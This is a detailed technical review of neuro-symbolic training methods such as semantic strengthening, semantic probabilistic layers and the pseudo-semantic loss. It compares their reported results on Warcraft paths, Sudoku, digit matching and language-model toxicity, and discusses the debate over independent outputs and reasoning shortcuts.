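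Joining two circuits into one that is again decomposable and deterministic is NP-hard in general. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck therefore require compatible circuits, which split their variables in the same order. Suppose an AND gate in each circuit covers A, B, C and D, and both gates split them into {A, B} and {C, D}. The two {A, B} parts can then be joined, and so can the two {C, D} parts. Each join is a smaller version of the same problem, and the new AND gate's inputs still share no variables. If one gate instead split the variables into {A, C} and {B, D}, the parts would overlap and could not be joined this way.

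Compatibility keeps a single join tractable, but the resulting circuit can be as large as the product of the two original sizes. In the worst case, joining ten circuits of 100 gates each would produce 10²⁰ gates. The budget τ is meant to stop the joining before circuits grow that large.

### What pairwise scores can miss

Scoring clauses in pairs can miss a dependence among three. In an example that is not from the paper, the clauses are "A differs from B", "B differs from C" and "A equals C", and each variable has probability 0.5. Each clause then has probability 0.5 and each pair has joint probability 0.25, so every pair scores 0. But any two of the clauses imply the third, so the probability of all three is 0.25, while the product of their individual probabilities is 0.125.

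The example does not depend on the probabilities being exactly 0.5. At 0.6 each, every pair scores only about 0.0007 nats, although the product is still only half the true value. If the algorithm joined two of the clauses, it could detect their dependence on the third in the next round, but such low scores give it almost no reason to join them in the first place.

### Three experiments

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck compared training the network alone, training it with the product t-norm (which treats the clauses as independent throughout), and training it with semantic strengthening.

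The first task was the Warcraft task from 2022, with the same maps and network.

In the second, the input was a picture of a 10-by-10 grid of handwritten digits, which the network had to divide into 50 pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent digits. Each pair forms a two-digit number, read downwards or from left to right, and the correct answer is the pairing whose numbers have the lowest sum. A pretrained ResNet-18 predicted the pairs directly.

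The third task was to complete 9-by-9 Sudokus with 10 empty cells. The dataset had 9,000 training puzzles and 1,000 test puzzles, and the network had ten convolutional layers. Each puzzle has one solution, so exact accuracy and the validity rate are the same.

| Task | Measure | Network alone | Product t-norm | Strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warcraft paths | Exact accuracy | 44.8% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
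| Warcraft paths | Validity rate | 56.9% | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| Digit matching | Exact accuracy | 9.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% |
| Digit matching | Validity rate | 10.0% | 12.9% | 18.4% |
| Sudoku | Both | 16.8% | 22.1% | 28.0% |

Semantic strengthening did best on every measure. Its largest gain over the product t-norm was 10.8 points of exact accuracy on Warcraft. On the matching task, it raised validity by 5.5 points but exact accuracy by only 2.8, so about half of the extra valid matchings were not minimum-weight.

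Even the best network here solved only 28% of the Sudokus with 10 empty cells, which a simple search program solves almost instantly. If its errors were independent across cells, that would correspond to getting about 88% of the empty cells right.

Training took at most 2 to 3 seconds per iteration for Warcraft and matching, and 7 seconds for Sudoku. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck call the added time "minuscule", but do not report times for the other two kinds of training.

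Ahmed and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs. On the 1,000 test Sudokus, the gap between 22.1% and 28.0% is about three standard errors, so the choice of test puzzles probably doesn't explain it, but differences between training runs could. No run joined clauses at random, so it is unclear whether the gains come from choosing pairs by mutual information or from joining any clauses at all. The paper also omits the values of η, κ and τ and the number of clauses joined by the end.

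The paper's most important omission is a comparison with the exact semantic loss. This comparison was possible for all three tasks, even though the paper motivates them by their huge numbers of valid outputs. The same group had published one for Warcraft in 2022. For matchings on a flat grid, a determinant formula from the 1960s gives the constraint probability quickly without a circuit.

If the given digits in a Sudoku count as certain, the solution is the only valid output, and the exact semantic loss equals the usual cross-entropy loss on the label. The exact constraint would therefore add no information to the training labels, but the two approximations raised accuracy by 5 and 11 points. Those gains must come from how the approximate losses affect training, or from tuning.

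### An approximation that beats the exact loss

On Warcraft, strengthening also scored well above the exact semantic loss that it approximates:

| Training | Year of result | Exact accuracy | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2022 and 2023 | 44.8% | 56.9% |
| Product t-norm | 2023 | 50.4% | 63.2% |
| Exact semantic loss | 2022 | 50.9% | 67.4% |
| Exact semantic loss + neuro-symbolic entropy | 2022 | 55.0% | 69.8% |
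| Strengthening | 2023 | 61.2% | 72.7% |

This is odd, because strengthening would become the exact semantic loss if it joined every clause. The 2023 paper doesn't mention the earlier score of 50.9%. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues repeated that score in 2024, so the group had not revised it.

The published descriptions do not explain the difference. Both papers describe the same maps, network, type of output and measure of accuracy, name PySDD as the compiler, and report identical scores for the plain network. The README for the *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Losses* (2023) code lists only data sources and scripts.

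The 2023 score may be higher because the two papers define a path differently, though neither paper gives its formula for Warcraft. The group has used more than one version of the task. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, each tile had four neighbours instead of eight, the network predicted the steps between tiles, and the constraint allowed only paths shorter than 29. Different tuning or longer training could also have raised the 2023 score, and the approximate loss may even be easier to train with than the exact one. The comparison with the product t-norm is safer evidence for the method because it comes from a single paper.

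Later Warcraft scores aren't directly comparable because the measures differ. *Casper*, for example, requires a predicted path to match the label edge for edge, so a different path with the same total weight counts as wrong.

### Independent tests and later approximations

Maene and colleagues independently tested semantic strengthening. They compared approximate gradients with exact ones at the start of training, when the outputs are near 0.5. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction.

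On 100 instances of ROAD-R, a set of traffic rules for self-driving cars, strengthening with κ = 100 scored 0.895 ± 0.019. The plain product t-norm scored 0.918 ± 0.005, so joining clauses made the gradient slightly worse. This can happen because errors from different pairs may cancel, so correcting only some of them can increase the total error.

Maene and colleagues took harder problems from three years of a model counting competition, where programs compute constraint probabilities for large formulas. Strengthening exceeded the five-minute limit per gradient on at least one problem from each year, which they attribute to the quadratic number of pairs. The product t-norm finished every problem, with average similarities between 0.54 and 0.64.

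The test is somewhat unfavourable to strengthening, which is supposed to pick its pairs as the network learns, because Maene and colleagues used random outputs and didn't train a network with it. Their clauses were also short lists of alternatives and far more numerous than the rows and columns of a Sudoku. Still, the results show that the method doesn't reliably improve on its starting point and that it needs a constraint with few clauses.

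They also proved that estimating the gradient to within a chosen relative error, with high probability, is NP-hard in general, which limits every fast approximation. Their own estimator, WeightME, uses a solver to sample valid outputs directly, which can be slow. It reached similarities of 0.72 to 0.82 on the competition problems and 0.955 on ROAD-R.

Other methods approximate different parts of the problem. *A-NeSI* trains a second neural network to predict the constraint probability. *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (2024) samples possible explanations of a label, which on Warcraft are sets of tile costs that give the labelled path the lowest total cost. *CTSketch* (2025) compresses each clause into a tensor train, a chain of small matrices that are multiplied to look up a value. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, CTSketch still treats overlapping clauses, such as those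 in Sudoku, as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

The 2026 paper compresses the clauses' joint table after each multiplication so that all the clauses can be joined. Some compression methods have a known upper bound on the error in the constraint probability, which the independence assumption lacks. For 9-by-9 Sudoku with uniform predictions, methods in the same family as semantic strengthening estimated the number of valid grids at practically zero. Joining more clauses before the final multiplication greatly improved the estimates, which supports the basic idea of strengthening. Compression gave the most accurate counts, although some heavily compressed versions got the total about right without identifying actual valid grids as valid.

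A poor estimate of the probability does not always harm learning. When networks had to read Sudokus from images, those trained with all clauses treated as independent identified close to 99% of the digits, about as many as those trained with more accurate methods. Treating clauses as independent did worse on adding and multiplying long numbers, because the carry out of one column must equal the carry into the next, and independent clauses can use different values for the same carry. Strengthening is designed to restore this type of dependence, but the arithmetic experiments did not include strengthening.

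## The dispute over independent outputs and the methods that followed, 2022 to 2026

Both methods assume independent outputs. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that this assumption makes networks overconfident and hard to train.

Their example is a traffic light that may not show red and green at once. Three outputs are valid: only red, only green, and both off. With independent outputs, the semantic loss is

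−log (1 − P(red) × P(green)),

which is 0 only if P(red) or P(green) is 0. A network can therefore satisfy the rule fully only by ruling out one of the lights, although the rule gives no reason to rule out either. It cannot give "only red" and "only green" a probability of ½ each. If it sets both lights to ½, the forbidden combination gets 25%.

The general theorem uses implicants. An implicant is a setting of some variables, such as "red is off", that guarantees the constraint whatever values the other variables take. With independent outputs, the semantic loss is 0 exactly when the outputs with probability 0 or 1 form an implicant. The remaining outputs can have any probability.

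Stricter constraints require the model to be more certain. In the sushi task, flipping any single output makes a valid ranking invalid, so every implicant fixes all 16 outputs. The loss therefore reaches 0 only when the model is completely certain of one ranking.

The neuro-symbolic entropy term can further reduce the set of minima, though van Krieken and colleagues do not discuss this. For the traffic light, the semantic loss is 0 whenever either red or green is certainly off, whatever the probability of the other. Adding the entropy term leaves a total of 0 at only three points, one for each valid output. For the sushi rankings, the term removes no minima, since each one is already a single ranking. It can only affect which minimum training reaches and how.

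Semantic strengthening has the same minima as the exact semantic loss. Whether or not clauses have been joined, the product of their probabilities is 1 only if every clause has probability 1, and then the whole constraint has probability 1 too.

Minima can also be isolated from each other. If exactly one of two outputs must be true, the only minima are the two valid outputs. To get from one to the other, a network has to pass through a point where the constraint probability is at most ½ and the loss is at least 0.69. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that the loss is convex in the output probabilities only if the constraint fixes some variables and leaves the rest free.

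One possible defence of independent outputs is that the invalid combinations can be discarded afterwards. If both lights have probability ½, this leaves each of the three valid outputs with probability ⅓. But the semantic loss at those probabilities is 0.29, so training moves the network away from them and towards giving one light a probability of 0.

### Maximizing entropy instead

Van Krieken and colleagues also tried the opposite of neuro-symbolic entropy regularization. They added a term that rewards an even spread over the three valid outputs and minimized the combined loss directly, without images.

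With independent outputs, this only pushed the probabilities towards "both off". When the term had a weight of 0.1, every run ended at the same point, with a probability of 0.023 for red and green together. By symmetry, each light was on with a probability of about 0.15, and both were off with a probability of about 0.72. This is far from an even spread and slightly breaks the rule.

The term worked better when each of the four combinations had its own probability. Without it, the runs satisfied the rule but each tended towards a single output. A weight of 0.1 brought them all close to an even spread. A weight of 0.01 nearly preserved the valid outputs' initial relative probabilities, which is what a rule without further evidence should do. Van Krieken and colleagues add that finding such a weight in practice would be extremely hard.

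### The reply: negative examples

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) blame the lack of negative examples, which are inputs correctly labeled as breaking the rule. The loss for these examples is −log (1 − constraint probability).

They represented each light by an image of a handwritten digit, a 1 for "on" and a 0 for "off". Two networks read one light each, and the 3,200 training examples were labelled only by whether the pair obeyed the rule. The networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly when trained with negative examples, but without those examples they predicted "both off" for every pair, even for two 1s.

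A single network with one output for each of the four combinations did worse, although it can represent any distribution over them. Even with negative examples, it came to predict the same one of the three valid combinations for every valid pair. Faronius and Dos Martires conclude that independent outputs helped learning here.

They call the loss without negative examples a "truncated" semantic loss. The name is a little unfair to van Krieken and colleagues, because Xu and colleagues' original loss had no term for violations either. Ahmed and his co-authors extended that original loss in 2022 and 2023.

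They also argue that the analysis of the semantic loss alone does not apply to semi-supervised learning, where that loss only supplements the ordinary loss on labelled examples. This point bears more directly on those two methods than their other one.

### The answer: reasoning shortcuts

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that the traffic light was an easy test. Only a pair of 1s breaks the rule, so every negative example amounts to two labelled 1s. Once a network recognizes 1s, it can learn to recognize the 0s from the remaining pairs.

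They replaced the rule with XOR, where the label is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong reading of the input that satisfies the constraint and fits the training labels. All 20 runs with independent outputs learned to predict the labels, but 11 learned the swapped digits, with high confidence.

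Nothing in the data favours the correct reading, so the best a network can do is give both readings a probability of ½. A network with independent outputs can't do this, because if each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, all four combinations have probability ¼ and the network can no longer predict the label. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that networks with independent outputs can represent uncertainty between readings only in rare cases, such as when the label fixes one variable and contains no information about another.

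They also tested two kinds of network without the independence assumption. One had an output for each combination of digits, and the other used its prediction for the first digit to help predict the second. They trained each with the semantic loss and with a loss that favors spreading probability evenly over the combinations that fit the label. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Label accuracy was above 99.7% in every row.

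| Network | Loss | Traffic light: digits correct | Traffic light: calibration error | XOR: digits correct | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | Semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.2 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| One output per combination | Semantic loss | 69.3% | 29.7 | 53.6% | 45.0 |
| One output per combination | Even spread | 75.7% | 0.8 | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| One digit after the other | Semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.1 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
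| One digit after the other | Even spread | 88.8% | 15.0 | 51.0% | 10.2 |

For XOR, the calibration error is more informative, because no method can tell the two readings apart. With the semantic loss, the network that read one digit after the other did no better than the one with independent outputs. So although the independence assumption prevents networks from representing uncertainty about the shortcut, it is not why they learn it. A network without the assumption still needs a loss that rewards uncertainty.

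No single combination of network and loss did well on both tasks. Van Krieken and colleagues say the network that read one digit after the other managed both, but it needed the semantic loss for the traffic light and the even-spread loss for XOR.

### How far this applies to the 2022 and 2023 experiments

In the digit tests, the labels covered only the result of the rule. Most experiments with neuro-symbolic entropy and all those with semantic strengthening had labels for the outputs themselves, such as the correct edges, ranks, tiles or digits. A swapped reading would contradict these labels, so this kind of reasoning shortcut can't arise there. The lack of negative examples matters little for the same reason.

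The exception is the 2022 test on extracting relations from text, where most of the training data had no labels. On unlabelled sentences, the network was trained with only the constraint and entropy terms, which is close to the setting that van Krieken and colleagues criticized in 2024. The labelled sentences counteract the problem, as Faronius and Dos Martires argue, but less so when there are few of them. With 3 or 5 labels per relation on SciERC, adding neuro-symbolic entropy lowered the score, though the drop was within the wide error margins.

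Many Warcraft maps have several optimal routes. Even with full labels, a network with independent outputs can't give two of them a probability of ½ each, because some probability also goes to mixtures of the two. Neuro-symbolic entropy regularization avoids this by concentrating the probability on one route. Three later methods from the UCLA group instead let the outputs depend on each other.

### Semantic probabilistic layers, 2022

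*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* replaces the network's last layer with one that can't produce an invalid output. (One of its authors, Antonio Vergari, later co-wrote both papers by van Krieken and colleagues.) The probability of an output y is

P(y) = q(y) × c(y) / Z.

Here q is a distribution that the network learns, c(y) is 1 if y is valid and 0 if not, and Z is the total probability of valid outputs under q. Invalid outputs have probability 0 even before training.

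The network trains on the labels alone, with the loss −log q(correct output) + log Z. The semantic loss, −log Z, appears here with the opposite sign. Because the layer discards invalid outputs, training no longer has to push q away from them, so it no longer pushes the network to rule out one of the lights.

The distribution q can be a mixture of several independent distributions or a richer circuit. If q is a separate circuit, it must be compatible with the constraint's circuit, as in semantic strengthening. Van Krieken and colleagues examined mixtures of independent distributions in 2024. Two components are enough to connect the minima of the semantic loss, but representing every distribution over the valid outputs can take exponentially many components.

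Ahmed and his co-authors compared the layer directly with neuro-symbolic entropy on the two small tasks:

| Task | Method | Exact accuracy | Single labels correct | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Neuro-symbolic entropy | 30.1% | 83.0% | 91.6% |
| Grid paths | Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | Neuro-symbolic entropy | 18.2% | 71.5% | 96.0% |
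| Sushi rankings | Semantic probabilistic layer | 20.8% | 72.4% | 100% |

The layer did best on every measure. It got 24 more of the 320 test grids exactly right, a lead of about two standard errors, but its lead on the rankings could be noise. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the guarantee from the effect of the more flexible distribution. Most of the layer's paths and rankings were still wrong, although all were valid.

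In this paper, Van den Broeck and his co-authors argued for guaranteeing that predictions satisfy the constraints, because penalties during training cannot do so and invalid predictions can be harmful and expensive in areas such as drug discovery. Later results support their point about penalties. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, validity rates with the semantic loss were only 23% to 42% on Sudoku, whereas the layer's predictions satisfy the formula by construction.

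However, the guarantee covers only the formula as written, which may be wrong. One formula that a language model wrote for that study allowed only 2% of the combinations it should have, and so excluded most of the training labels. A layer that enforces such a formula cannot output those labels, while a network with a soft penalty still can.

### The pseudo-semantic loss, 2023

Autoregressive networks, which include most language models, generate outputs one after another, and each output depends on the earlier ones. They can represent two separate routes, but for them even the probability that a single variable is true is #P-hard to compute. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, approximated the constraint probability in three steps:

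1. Draw one complete output from the network.
2. At each position, compute the probability of every possible value while the rest of the sample stays fixed.
3. Treat these probabilities as independent outputs and feed them into the constraint's logical circuit.

For a 9-by-9 Sudoku, the second step requires evaluating 81 × 9 = 729 grids for each sample. The method again assumes independence, but only in the neighbourhood of the sample. The network can still spread its probability over different routes, because different samples can follow different routes.

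On Sudokus with 10 empty cells, the new loss raised a recurrent network's accuracy from 22.4% to 28.2%. Semantic strengthening had already reached 28.0% on the same dataset with independent outputs, but the comparison omits this result. It lists 22.1% for the "semantic loss" with independent outputs, the score that the semantic strengthening paper gives for the product t-norm. The paper on the new loss mentions strengthening only as a fallback for constraints without a compact circuit, and does not compare the new loss with neuro-symbolic entropy.

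The group also applied the loss to GPT-2, a small language model, with the constraint that no word from a list of slurs and swear words may appear. They measured how often a prompt led to at least one continuation in 25 that an automatic classifier rated as toxic. The rate was 34.1% for the original model, 14.1% after fine-tuning on its own non-toxic text, and 9.8% with the new loss added. Adding the loss did not make the fine-tuned model worse at predicting ordinary text.

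### Locally constrained resampling, 2024

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, used the same local approximation at generation time, without retraining the network. The usual way to constrain a language model is to block every next word that would make a valid text impossible. The result is always valid, but a word that is likely at one step can lead to a text to which the model assigns a low probability as a whole.

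The new method instead draws a complete text and builds the independent distribution around it. It then uses the circuit to remove invalid outputs and draws a text from the rest. It repeats this to produce several candidates and picks one at random, with weights that correct for the approximation. Every result is valid, and with enough candidates the results follow the model's own distribution over valid texts.

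With this method, Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, solved all the Sudokus with 10 empty cells. Without constraints, GPT-4o mini solved 44.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 26.2%. But each puzzle has only one valid solution, so a method that guarantees a valid solution also guarantees the right answer, whatever the language model contributes.

The toxicity test is more informative. Llama 3 8B produced at least one toxic continuation for 38.3% of the prompts that were already toxic. Blocking listed words one at a time reduced this to 32.4%, and resampling with the same list reduced it to 28.0%. The remaining toxic continuations contain no listed word, so the constraint does not cover them.

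Warcraft is the one task on which the group tested all three later methods:

| Network | Added method | Exact accuracy | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | None | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Independent outputs | Semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| Independent outputs | Semantic probabilistic layer (replaces the last layer) | 78.2% | 100% |
| Autoregressive | None | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Autoregressive | Pseudo-semantic loss | 66.0% | 79.0% |
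| Autoregressive | Locally constrained resampling | 78.1% | 100% |

The unconstrained autoregressive network did better than the semantic loss with independent outputs. This suggests that modeling dependence between outputs helps even when all the labels are available, although the networks also differ in other ways. The two methods that guarantee validity have the highest exact accuracy, but their near tie may be a coincidence because the 2022 paper used a stricter measure. Neuro-symbolic entropy and semantic strengthening are not in the table because their scores come from experiments with a weaker plain network.

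### Related work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both soft penalties and guarantees, and *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) presents them as the two ways to make predictions respect a rule. Independent outputs also remain in use, and *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) combines them with compiled circuits, as the two UCLA methods do.

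Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, avoid circuits. They first train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a solution step by step, on labelled examples. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct or valid solution and 0 otherwise. Checking one solution is much easier than summing over all of them, but the reward does not guarantee that the model's solutions are valid. Their tests include Sudoku, path prediction and preference rankings.

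*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) adds a loss term that rewards high entropy, whereas the 2022 method penalizes it. The term's weight falls to zero by halfway through training. Early on, the term keeps the outputs from settling near 0 or 1 too soon, which helped the network avoid poor local minima.
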